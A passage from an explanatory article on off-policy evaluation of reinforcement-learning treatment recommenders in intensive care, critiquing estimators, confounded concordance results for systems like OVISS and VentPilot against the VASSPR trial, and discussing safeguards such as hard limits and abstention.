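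The problem is worse if the policy also learned in that simulator. In *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, Li, Li and Li (2026) review a policy for weaning patients off heart pumps. Its developers used the records of 379 patients and estimated the policy's value only inside a simulator learned from those records. Li, Li and Li conclude that a simulator cannot provide independent validation of a policy optimised against it. They also warn about information that the record contains but the doctor did not yet have. For example, a database may file a blood result under the time of the blood draw, even though the ward saw it an hour later. A policy that uses the result will then look better on old data than it would be at the bedside.

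### Correcting a prediction with real outcomes

Doubly robust estimators start from a prediction and correct it using the patients whose care matched. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all patients of

V̂(s) + [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × [r − R̂(s, a)]

V̂(s) is the patient's predicted reward under the policy, R̂(s, a) is the predicted reward for the treatment the patient actually received, and r is the observed reward. Suppose a model predicts 70% survival under the policy. Doctors followed the policy's advice for half the patients, who therefore have a weight of 2, and only 60% of them survived. The average correction is ½ × 2 × (−10) = −10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 60%.

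With several decisions, the calculation runs backwards from the last one:

Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + [π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)] × [rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Yu and Huang (2023) explain in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* why this is steadier than importance sampling. If the prediction is good, the gap between it and the real outcome is much smaller than the outcome itself, so the weights multiply a smaller number.

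With enough data, the doubly robust estimate is right if either the model of outcomes or the model of doctors' choices is right, and researchers needn't know which. But both models use the same recorded state, so both can be wrong if nobody recorded how sick the patients were. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that the correction also still depends on the effective sample size. With ten decisions per patient and a 50% chance that the doctor and the rule agree on each, the correction for final outcomes would come entirely from about ten of 10,000 patients.

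Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy seemed to do better than the doctors when they evaluated it with a weighted doubly robust estimator. With weighted importance sampling, which doesn't use a predictive model, the estimates were more spread out and the apparent advantage disappeared. They attribute at least part of that advantage to the first estimator's predictive model, which overestimated how well the policy would do.

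### What the records have to preserve

Each of these methods fails if the data leave out a distinction it needs. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) identify exactly which distinctions those are when there is one decision to make. They study data that were simplified before release, as when Yahoo reduced 1,193 facts about each reader of its news page to six numbers.

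They prove that released data determine a policy's value only if, for each action, the weight π/μ is the same for all patients whose released records look alike. In the invented hospital with the unrecorded severity, evaluating a policy of giving everyone the drug requires a weight of 1.25 for treated severe patients and 5 for treated mild ones, as in the covariate balance check. If the release omits severity, nobody can tell which patient should get which weight. The policy's value then can't be determined, even though the policy itself ignores severity, and data on more patients treated in the same way won't help.

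If the doctors had chosen treatments by tossing a coin, both weights would be 2 and the released data could safely omit severity. Evaluating a policy of treating only severe patients would still require severity, because the weights would be 2 for severe patients and 0 for the others. Whether a dataset is good enough for off-policy evaluation therefore depends on the policy and on how doctors chose treatments. Sometimes the data can determine the difference in value between two policies without determining the value of either.

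Lee, Zou and Kosorok also propose a fix, which is to add a label to each released record to separate the patients who need different weights. In 24 tasks built from video-recommendation data, up to 64 labels per record cut the range of possible answers by a median of 93%. The method would be harder to use in a hospital because it needs the true probability of each past choice, which doctors don't record. The theorem is still a useful warning for medical researchers, who simplify records in much the same way when they sort patients into a few hundred states.

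### Patients whose care happened to match

Many studies report a concordance analysis, which compares patients whose care matched a policy's advice with patients whose care did not. This method is easier to explain to doctors than any of these estimators.

VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, is a recent example. A team from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU published the study in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), the study included 4,296 adults. The team used data from 3,002 to develop the system, 283 in Seoul to test it and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic to test it again. VentPilot learned from past care and from the preferences of intensive-care doctors.

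The outcome was ventilator-free days, usually defined as the days within a fixed period that a patient is alive and breathing without a ventilator. After weighting to make the groups comparable, patients whose care more closely matched VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more of these days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic.

Those differences are large, but they could arise because care matches the software's advice more often for patients who are easy to treat. Staff and software will both choose ordinary settings for a patient who is recovering smoothly, but they are more likely to disagree about a patient whose lungs are failing, who may need unusual settings. As an invented example, suppose 100 easy patients will have 20 ventilator-free days each and 100 difficult patients will have 10, regardless of treatment. Care matches the advice for 80 of the easy patients and 20 of the difficult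 ones. The matching group then averages 18 ventilator-free days and the other group 12, a difference of 6 days even though the advice has no effect.

Adjustment would remove the whole 6-day difference if the records correctly showed which patients were easy. If the records mislabel one patient in five, 4.4 days of the difference remain.

Treatment that matches the policy may also be a sign of a better hospital. A well-staffed unit that follows guidelines closely will often agree with a policy trained on expert preferences, and its patients may do better because the nurses turn them on time and catch infections early. Each VentPilot test used patients from a single institution, which limits this problem, though teams within an institution differ too. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of RL for herbal prescriptions, likewise cautions that the patients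 in its own data whose care matched the policy may have been better managed in other ways.

The level of agreement also depends on what counts as a match. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, the protocol for an observational study of another ventilator system, measures the share of time that staff's settings fall within the software's recommended range. This is sensible, but a wider range would increase agreement without improving the advice.

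VentPilot's developers also ran a fitted Q-evaluation, which favoured the system over the doctors. This is a separate result, measured in units of reward, and it doesn't show that the 5.0 days are a treatment effect. The developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for clinical evaluation. A randomised trial could measure the same outcome. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) did so for a different automated system and found no gain. VentPilot might do better, but no trial has yet assigned patients to it.

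### Checks that can expose a misleading estimate

Zhao recommends comparing a learned policy with simple clinical rules as well as with past care. If following the guideline scores as well as the neural network, there is little reason to use the network. Deliberately bad policies are useful for testing the estimator itself. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated one policy that chose sepsis treatments at random and another that never treated anybody. Their median scores were fairly close to those of the doctors and the learned policy. If an estimator can't clearly separate good care from random care, its scores are weak evidence of subtler differences between policies.

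Negative controls apply the same idea to outcomes. The researcher repeats the analysis with an outcome that the treatment can't affect. Cholesterol drugs, for instance, don't prevent broken wrists. If patients whose prescriptions matched Duramax's advice also broke fewer wrists, they must have differed from the other patients in some other way, perhaps by being younger or more careful, and that difference could explain their fewer heart attacks. Finding no difference in broken wrists is less informative, because a hidden difference between the patients may affect hearts and not wrists.

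An E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away. If RR is the risk ratio, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other (inverted if it is below 1), then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If a treatment seems to halve deaths, its risk ratio is 0.5, which inverts to 2 and gives an E-value of 3.4. To account for the whole effect, an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and death by risk ratios of at least 3.4 each, beyond everything the researchers adjusted for. *ABC’S of AI* reports an E-value of only 1.46 for the vasopressin system OVISS, so a much weaker confounder would be enough to account for its effect. Whether such a confounder exists can't be determined from the E-value, so readers have to judge that from what they know of the disease.

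A high E-value can also be misleading. In the stroke study, fitted Q-evaluation initially put the learned policy ahead of the doctors by 0.0101 units of reward (p = 0.0002), with an E-value of 18.37. The reward was based mainly on disability three months later, which depends heavily on the stroke's severity. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from what was known before treatment, and rewarded only the difference between actual and predicted disability. After a similar correction to a reward based on early deterioration, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance.

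The E-value of 18.37 is less impressive than it looks. Rhee's method divides the advantage by its standard error and takes the exponential to get a risk ratio. The result is a risk ratio of about 9 for an improvement of roughly 0.06 points on a disability scale from 0 to 6. With more patients, the standard error would shrink and the E-value would rise, even if the benefit stayed the same.

The comparison with the corrected reward is not quite fair either, because that reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery. In a second test, which used disability after a year in 35,744 patients, Rhee changed only the subtraction, and the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

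In principle, that subtraction should leave the gap between the policies unchanged, because a prediction from before treatment takes the same amount away from both. The gap's disappearance suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not properly separated the severity of the stroke from the effect of the drugs. One possible reason is that the prediction used 743 characteristics and the policy's state only 421. Rhee warns that the subtraction may also remove about a quarter of any real benefit, but that is too little to explain the result. The drugs are meant to prevent another stroke, so further strokes are a more direct test, and an analysis of them found no significant reduction either.

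Testing on new hospitals and later years can catch policies that have learned one hospital's habits. Zhao notes that the usual random split into training and test patients hides changes over time. Lee and colleagues avoided this by testing their diuretic policy on a later year. They also checked that their estimate of mortality under the doctors' own policy matched the actual rate of 6.2%. This check is useful because a mismatch would mean that practice had changed or that the states described patients poorly. But it is easy to pass, since when the policy being evaluated is the doctors' own, the weights are all close to 1 and the method mostly averages the observed outcomes.

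A result that holds up in a second hospital may still be wrong in both hospitals, because doctors everywhere give more treatment to sicker patients. The second hospital's records may also contain just as few examples of the unfamiliar states that a new policy can lead patients into.

### When the estimators agree

Researchers often run several estimators and take comfort if they all favour the new policy. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, report these estimates on held-out patients:

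| Estimator | Learned policy | Doctors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

All three methods estimate a higher value for the learned policy than for the doctors' policy. But their estimates for the doctors' policy range from 8.60 to 17.76, even though the records show that policy's actual results. Unless the methods used different scales, at least one of these estimates is wrong by several points, while the claimed improvement is less than one point.

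Disagreement between estimators shows that something is wrong with at least one of them, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. Zhao treats agreement as a diagnostic, not as a reason to ignore the assumptions the estimators share.

In the invented hospital where severity is unrecorded, importance sampling, its weighted form, fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust estimator all put the value of never giving the drug at 80%, but the true value is 65%. The effective sample size is adequate, at 100, yet the 95% confidence interval, from about 72% to 88%, excludes the true value.

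## What have trials in patients shown?

Several estimators can agree on a survival rate that is 15 percentage points too high, so researchers eventually have to assign care to patients and count the deaths. Nobody has yet done this with OVISS, the RL system for deciding when to start vasopressin in septic shock. But in October 2026 researchers announced the results of VASSPR, a trial in which hospitals started the drug either earlier or later, in random order. OVISS had recommended starting earlier than doctors usually do, and VASSPR found no significant benefit from an earlier start.

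### How OVISS learned when to start

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) developed a rule for when to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine. They developed it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and held out 628 others for a first test. They then tested it on 10,217 patients from elsewhere: 3,056 in MIMIC-IV, 910 in eICU and 6,251 from 18 University of Pittsburgh Medical Center hospitals.

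The researchers divided each stay into one-hour blocks. A patient's record ended when the patient had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, left intensive care, or reached hour 120. The state in each block included 14 changing measurements, such as blood pressure, lactate and the norepinephrine dose. The only choice was whether to start vasopressin, so OVISS does not recommend a dose or when to stop.

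The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website that appraises intensive-care research, lists the rewards:

- death: −20
- each hour survived: +1
- lower lactate over the next six hours: +1
- low blood pressure back on target within four hours: +1
- a better SOFA score over the next six hours: +3
- less norepinephrine over the next four hours: +1

The review points out that these numbers can give a death the same score as a survival. A patient well enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival, and one who dies there after 44 hours earns 44 − 20, which is also 24. By the same arithmetic, a patient who dies after 100 hours earns 80. A treatment that ended shock quickly could therefore lower the total, although the points for lactate, blood pressure and organ function have the opposite effect.

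OVISS used fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation using a fitted model. According to The Bottom Line, the method did not penalize actions that doctors had never taken in a given state. OVISS therefore lacked the protection against overrating rare treatments that conservative Q-learning provides.

### Vasopressin for nearly everyone

In the 10,217 outside patients, the rule and the doctors differed widely:

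| | Doctors | OVISS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Middle half of those doses | 0.17 to 0.69 | 0.08 to 0.45 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Doctors gave vasopressin to almost half of the Boston patients but only a fifth of those in eICU, whereas OVISS recommended it for 87% to 89% of patients in every database. The difference in timing between OVISS and the doctors was less consistent. In Boston, the median start time recommended by OVISS was an hour later than the doctors'.

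Kalimouttou and colleagues first compared the two policies by weighted importance sampling. The estimated reward was 31 units higher for OVISS (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients, it was 15 units higher (95% confidence interval −48 to 129).

Few patients had been treated as the rule advised. OVISS recommended no vasopressin for 1,333 of the outside patients. Among those for whom both the rule and the doctors chose vasopressin, only 338 started it in the recommended hour. So at most 1,671 patients, or 16%, had care that matched the rule throughout. In the standard form of importance sampling, the other 84% would have a weight of zero. The article doesn't give an effective sample size.

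The better-known result comes from a concordance analysis that compared individual hours instead of whole stays. If OVISS recommended starting vasopressin at hour 4 and the doctors waited until hour 10, their care didn't match the rule for those six hours. After adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing dialysis or a similar kidney treatment were 53% lower, and the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

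These are associations, but the CHEST Physician headline *study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* presents the first as an effect. Kalimouttou and colleagues were more careful and called for randomised trials before anyone used the rule at the bedside.

### The checks for confounding

Confounding by severity would probably make OVISS look worse than it is, since the rule recommends more of a drug that doctors mostly give to the sickest patients. But other hidden factors could make it look better than it is. For example, if doctors decide not to escalate treatment for a dying patient, they don't add a second vasopressor, so the patient dies after care that went against OVISS's advice. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude such patients, but they aren't in The Bottom Line's list of OVISS's exclusions.

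The records also did not include the source of the infection or when doctors treated that source, for example by draining an abscess. *ABC’S of AI* lists antibiotics and bacterial culture results as missing too. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of a more watchful team.

The first of three checks gave an E-value of 1.46. Because death was common in these patients, the calculation starts from the square root of the odds ratio, which is 0.90. The same calculation for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, gives an E-value of only 1.27. A hidden factor linked to both matching care and survival by risk ratios of about 1.3 could be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

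The second check added characteristics of the hospital and the intensive-care unit. In the Pittsburgh data, the odds ratio was then 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. The researchers describe this as consistent with the main result. The direction is the same, but the interval now includes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

The third check tested for associations that should not exist. One was between following the rule and whether a death fell in an odd or even hour, and the researchers found none (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This makes some errors in the analysis less likely, but it is weak evidence about confounding. A patient whose doctors have stopped escalating treatment is about as likely to die in an odd hour as in an even one, so confounding from such patients would probably not change the test's result.

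Following a rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began, whatever the patient's condition, also had no significant association with death (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). Kalimouttou and colleagues treated this as an exposure that shouldn't matter. But if early vasopressin helped patients in general, it should have been linked to fewer deaths. The OVISS data therefore gave no sign that starting early in everyone would help.

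The main result also depended on design choices. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and was no longer significant (interval 0.79 to 1.11). As a rough guide, Gazi and colleagues say that a policy with discount factor γ accounts for rewards about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so this change shortened the horizon from about 100 hours to about 20. The result also lost significance when the researchers used two-hour blocks or weighted every part of the reward equally.

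None of these changes alone shows that the original result was wrong. Equal weights, for example, make death count for less, which is not an improvement. But a doctor has no particular reason to prefer one-hour blocks to two-hour blocks, so a benefit that depends on that choice is weak evidence for changing treatment.

Earlier trials also make such a large benefit surprising. *ABC’S of AI* cites pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, in which the relative risk of death was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), which is compatible with a small benefit or none. Those trials mostly tested whether to use the drugs rather than when to start them, so better timing could in principle produce a larger benefit.

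### A simple protocol that also seemed to save lives

de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, reports an even larger association with a rule that involved no machine learning. A hospital's protocol told doctors to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and to withhold it below that dose. Of 155 patients treated in 2023, 98 had care that followed the protocol and 57 did not. In the first group 30.6% died, compared with 52.6% in the second. After adjustment, the odds of death were still more than twice as high when doctors had departed from the protocol (odds ratio 2.27, interval 1.08 to 4.85).

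The make-up of the groups suggests another explanation. Of the 54 patients who received vasopressin, 35 started it as the protocol instructed and 19 started too early. The other 63 patients in the first group followed the protocol by never needing enough norepinephrine to qualify for vasopressin. Almost two-thirds of the patients with "correct" care were therefore in that group because their shock was milder. The second group included 38 patients whose norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 but who got no vasopressin.

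The adjustment included organ failure scores and other measures of severity, but it may not have removed the whole difference. de Nadal warns that the result can't establish causation. OVISS's hourly method handles changes in severity better than this comparison, but it still compares patients whose doctors chose to treat them differently.

### What VASSPR tested

In VASSPR, doctors didn't make that choice entirely on their own. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, describe how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between the two thresholds for adding vasopressin, 0.1 and 0.4 µg/kg/min of other vasopressors. Each hospital's starting threshold was chosen at random.

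This design compares each hospital mainly with itself. Both groups include patients from better-staffed hospitals and from winters with many infections. Patients stayed in the group they had entered when they first received a vasopressor, even if the hospital switched strategy the next day.

The hospitals built the strategies into their ordering software, so a doctor could order norepinephrine and vasopressin together and the nurse would start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached the threshold. The researchers planned to analyse each patient in their assigned group whether or not doctors followed the strategy. This keeps the groups comparable but makes any effect look smaller if doctors often ignored the strategy. Staff knew which strategy was in force, though this could hardly affect the count of deaths after 28 days.

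Peltan and colleagues designed the trial to follow up the hint from VASST about less severe shock. They didn't design it to test OVISS, since enrolment began in February 2024, over a year before the OVISS paper appeared. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite the same VASST hint in support of OVISS.

Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports that among 3,959 adults, starting vasopressin earlier did not improve survival, shorten hospital stays or speed recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more common in the early group, but the researchers found that this made no significant difference to outcomes that matter to patients. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no improvement in deaths or other outcomes. Peltan concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding the drug.

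### How large a benefit could VASSPR have missed?

Europa Press gives no death rates or confidence intervals, but we can roughly estimate the trial's precision from its size. If a third of the patients died, as the investigators expected, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two equal groups would be about 3 percentage points either way. Clustering within hospitals would widen it a little. So although the trial found no significant difference, there could still be a benefit of 1 or 2 points, which would matter a great deal in such a common disease.

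OVISS reported a larger effect. Peltan and colleagues expected 40% of patients whose vasopressor dose reached 0.1 to die. If matching OVISS's advice really cut the odds of death by 19% in every hour, about 34% of such patients would die, a fall of 6 percentage points.

VASSPR also included patients whose dose never reached 0.1, and neither strategy would change their treatment. The investigators originally planned to enroll 2,050 patients and expected 605 of them to stay below that dose. A 6-point benefit in the other 70% would average out to about 4 points across all patients. With 2,050 patients, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a 5.4-point difference. It enrolled nearly twice as many, which lowers the detectable difference to about 4 points.

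On these assumptions, VASSPR was about large enough to detect a benefit of the size OVISS reported. But the trial's two strategies differed less than following OVISS's advice differs from ignoring it. Patients whose dose went above 0.4 were supposed to get vasopressin under both strategies, but sooner under one. Doctors could also depart from either strategy. At de Nadal's hospital, over a third of patients were not treated according to the local protocol, and a similar rate in VASSPR would have made the two groups' treatment more alike.

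A pilot at the Cleveland Clinic addresses this problem. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a plan to randomise about 300 individual patients, using software built into the hospital's records system. The main aim is to test whether the software can produce two groups that actually start vasopressin at different doses. A trial that small couldn't settle whether an earlier start saves lives, but it could show how to run a larger trial with a clearer difference between the groups.

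### Does VASSPR count against OVISS?

VASSPR is strong evidence against the simplest interpretation of OVISS, that patients with septic shock generally do better if they get vasopressin earlier. VASSPR's later threshold, 0.4, is close to the median dose at which doctors in the OVISS data started the drug, 0.37. Its earlier threshold, 0.1, is below OVISS's own median of 0.20. If the benefit came from treating more people at lower doses, the early group in VASSPR should have received much of it.

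The kidney results show the same pattern. OVISS linked matching care to less than half the odds of dialysis, with a narrow confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.49. An effect near that size should be easier to detect than a modest reduction in deaths. The main secondary outcome in VASSPR's protocol was the number of days alive without dialysis, yet Deutsches Ärzteblatt reports no improvement in any outcome. A narrow interval doesn't rule out bias, and confounding is a more likely explanation for the OVISS result than a large drug effect that didn't appear in the trial.

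OVISS's defenders can reply that VASSPR tested two fixed thresholds, whereas OVISS chooses a time for each patient. A quarter of its recommended starts came at norepinephrine doses below 0.08, earlier than either VASSPR strategy, and a quarter came above 0.45, later than either. A rule like this could help even if neither threshold is better on average. Take two types of patient, with 100 of each (the figures are invented):

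| | Deaths if started early | Deaths if started late |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30 | 36 |
| Type 2 | 36 | 30 |
| All 200 | 66 | 66 |

A trial like VASSPR would find no difference here. A rule that started treatment early for type 1 and late for type 2 would reduce deaths from 66 to 60.

There are reasons to think that patients differ in how they respond to vasopressin. The Bottom Line notes that the drug's effects depend on the dose, on how depleted the patient's own vasopressin is, and on the effects of other drugs. OVISS also found no benefit from starting everyone at two hours, while the individual rule seemed to help, which fits the idea that patients differ.

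But OVISS can only tell the two types apart if its data distinguish them. Its advice depended most on the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. None of these directly measures how depleted the hormone is. They mostly describe how sick the patient is and how long they have been in shock, which doctors already take into account. OVISS also recommends the drug for 87% of patients, so nearly all of its advantage would have to come from choosing when to give it rather than who gets it.

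Kalimouttou and colleagues compared OVISS with three simpler rules, all of which did worse than the doctors. But the rules triggered treatment only when lactate was above 4 mmol/L, the norepinephrine dose was above 0.7 µg/kg/min, or blood pressure was low more than 12 hours into shock. *ABC'S of AI* objects that doctors wouldn't normally wait so long, and suggests fairer cutoffs of 2 mmol/L, 0.25 µg/kg/min and six hours. Without a comparison against rules like these, nobody can tell whether the more complex OVISS does better than a sensible threshold.

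The individual-timing defence is therefore possible, but it rests on the same observational result that the trial has made less believable. Before VASSPR, OVISS was supported by its own estimates and by the plausible idea that earlier vasopressin helps, but support from that idea is now much weaker. In 2025, The Bottom Line was still enthusiastic about testing an RL system at the bedside, with a doctor checking for dangerous advice, but wanted newer learning methods used first. That order seems reasonable, especially because OVISS's estimated benefit changes so much with the reward and the length of the time blocks.

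### Trials of reinforcement learning itself

VASSPR tested a treatment question that researchers had tried to answer with RL. Trials in which an RL system itself makes the decisions are rarer. Only three of the 50 offline studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had tested a model prospectively in people. Such trials are easiest to run when results appear quickly or a poor choice does little harm.

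Insulin dosing is an example of the first kind. A 2023 trial tested RL in people with type 2 diabetes, where blood sugar shows within hours whether a dose was too high or too low. Blood sugar is a real measure of health, and very low levels are dangerous in themselves. But much of the benefit of controlling it comes from preventing damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years, which a short trial can't measure.

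Most of the recent work involves support for everyday behaviour. Gazi and colleagues cite five trial reports from 2024 and 2025 in which RL personalised such support, for example by deciding whether to send a notification to someone's phone. They consider the approach promising. REINFORCE used RL to choose messages encouraging people to take their medicines, and the four-group PEARL trial applied it to exercise.

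Adherence and exercise are behavioural outcomes, and a change in either may have only a small effect on health. In an invented example, 10% of people would have a heart attack without a drug, and the drug prevents a fifth of those attacks when people take every dose. If messages raise the share of doses taken from 70% to 80%, and the benefit rises in proportion, heart attacks fall from 8.6% to 8.4%, or one fewer for every 500 people who get the messages. A trial could detect the change in adherence with a few hundred people, but would need hundreds of thousands to detect the change in heart attacks.

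To show that personalising messages with RL helps, a trial has to compare it with sending the same messages at random or by a fixed rule. If the comparison group gets no messages, the RL group may do better just because it got messages, even if the learning added nothing.

These trials avoid one of the worst problems with hospital records. The program can choose partly at random and record the probability of each choice, so researchers don't have to guess why one person got a message and another did not. Experimentation is still limited, because people who find the messages irritating may delete the app. Gazi and colleagues also warn that what a system learned in one trial may apply poorly to the next, because groups of users differ and technology changes within a few years.

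## What safeguards should a treatment-recommending system have before and after it reaches patients?

The software, the doctor and the hospital have to protect a patient in septic shock from a bad dose, because the patient cannot opt out, as someone tired of an app's messages can by deleting the app.

### Hard limits and penalties

Designers can bar the software from recommending certain actions. For instance, if a patient's blood pressure is already high, the program removes the maximum vasopressor dose from its options before it compares Q-values. A penalty for choosing that dose is weaker protection, since other rewards can outweigh it.

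An experiment on the AI Clinician gives an idea of how much weaker. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, worked with clinical experts to define four hazards:

- no vasopressor and little or no fluid for a patient with very low blood pressure;
- the maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure;
- no fluid for a patient who has low blood pressure and probably lacks fluid;
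- the maximum fluid dose for a patient with normal blood pressure who has already retained more than 10 litres.

They retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, then counted such decisions across 984,269 points in the records:

| Decision-maker | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
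| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

Retraining the system with a penalty for hazardous actions removed fewer than 6% of the original system's hazardous recommendations, whereas a hard limit would have removed them all. Festor and colleagues present the result as a success because the retrained system chose hazardous actions 12% less often than the doctors did.

One reason may be that the penalty is too small. On the AI Clinician's original scale from −100 to +100, 30 points are equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival, ignoring discounting. The policy would still choose a hazardous dose if its estimated survival was more than 15 percentage points above any alternative's, and a few patients who survived by chance can produce such an estimate. Another reason may be that the policy gives one action to a whole cluster of patients, so a dose that suits most of them can be hazardous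 for the few whose blood pressure is high. A hard limit can instead check each patient's own reading.

Festor and colleagues also report that the penalty reduced the policy's performance only slightly, because its estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90. On the original scale, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died of sepsis, so these estimates are a poor guide to how much the penalty reduced performance.

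Hard limits also have drawbacks. The doctors' decisions met the definition of the first hazard 15,630 times, and those patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate. Their doctors may have chosen to tolerate low blood pressure in someone who was otherwise fairly well. A rule against doing nothing would make the software recommend a drug for all of them. Other patients, such as some with bleeding around the brain, need abnormally high blood pressure. It therefore seems better to limit what the software can recommend than what a doctor can prescribe. A list of limits also covers only the hazards somebody thought of, and this one doesn't yet include giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

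The limits should apply during training as well as at the bedside. Suppose the software ranks treatment B above treatment A only because a dangerous dose scored well as the follow-up when B fails. If the software blocks that dose only at the bedside, it will still recommend B, but will have nothing good to offer the patients in whom B fails. Some RL methods limit the average amount of harm, but Zhao cautions that this may be inadequate when a rare violation is severe.

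### Abstaining where the data are thin

Conservative learning lowers the score of a rare action, but the policy still has to recommend something unless it is allowed to abstain. Li and colleagues propose that a policy give no recommendation if its preferred action was never taken in similar patients. Zhao would use uncertainty to choose between several responses, such as asking for another test, offering fewer options or calling a senior doctor.

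Someone has to decide how many similar patients the system needs before it can recommend a treatment. Sepsis studies often allow any action that doctors took at least five times in a given patient state. That minimum is low, because even if all five patients survived, the true survival rate could still be as low as 48%. Raising the minimum to 50 would make the estimates steadier, but the software would more often be unable to make a recommendation.

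The system would also abstain mostly on unusual patients, and doctors may want help with those most of all. Abstaining is still safer than guessing, but it limits how much good the system can do, and any estimate of its benefit should count only the patients for whom it gives advice. Abstaining doesn't protect against confounding either.

### Offering several near-equal options

The data often can't distinguish the best treatment from the second best. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that recommends a set of treatments with similar estimated results. The doctor then chooses among them using information the reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's wishes.

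The method first estimates V*(s), the value of state s under the best possible policy. It then keeps every action that satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

where ζ is the share of the value that the designers are willing to give up. If the reward is 1 for survival, the best treatment gives an 80% chance and ζ is 0.05, a treatment stays in the set if it gives at least 76%. For a patient whose best chance is 20%, the cut-off is 19%. Tang and colleagues preferred a proportional margin because a fixed one could do far more damage, relatively, to a very sick patient.

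The Q-value in this formula assumes that the doctor will pick the worst option from every later set. Without that assumption, small losses could compound. A doctor who gave up 5% of the remaining value at each of 18 decisions could end with only 40% of the original value.

Tang and colleagues tried the method on 20,940 sepsis patients from the Boston database, using the AI Clinician's states and the same reward scale. With ζ at 0.05, half of the states had more than one option. The estimated cost depended on the estimator:

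| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Single best action | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Set of near-equal actions | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The sets lose between 2.5 and 7.3 points, or very roughly 1 to 4 percentage points of survival. That is a large loss for treatments described as near-equal, since a drug that improved survival in septic shock by 4 percentage points would be a major advance. The estimates have all the usual weaknesses of off-policy evaluation, but they suggest that designers should set ζ according to how many extra deaths they would accept.

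The healthier states had more options on average than the sicker ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. That may be true, but the formula produces some of this pattern by itself. With death at −100, a patient with a 95% chance of survival has a value of 90 and a margin of 4.5 points. At a 55% chance, the value is 10 and the margin is only half a point. Below 50%, the value is negative, and the method goes back to assuming the single best action.

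In certain states, the sets strangely included both very high doses of fluid and vasopressor and no treatment at all, as near-equal options. Tang and colleagues think these patients may have been so ill that maximum treatment and none led to the same result. Confounding could also explain it, if doctors withheld treatment only from patients who looked better in person than in their records. Either way, a choice between maximum treatment and none is of little use to a doctor, and it would be better for the software to make no recommendation.

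### Flagging treatments that may rule out recovery

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) looks for treatments to avoid, which is easier than finding the best treatment. It defines a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does, and a dangerous treatment as one that is likely to lead to a dead-end.

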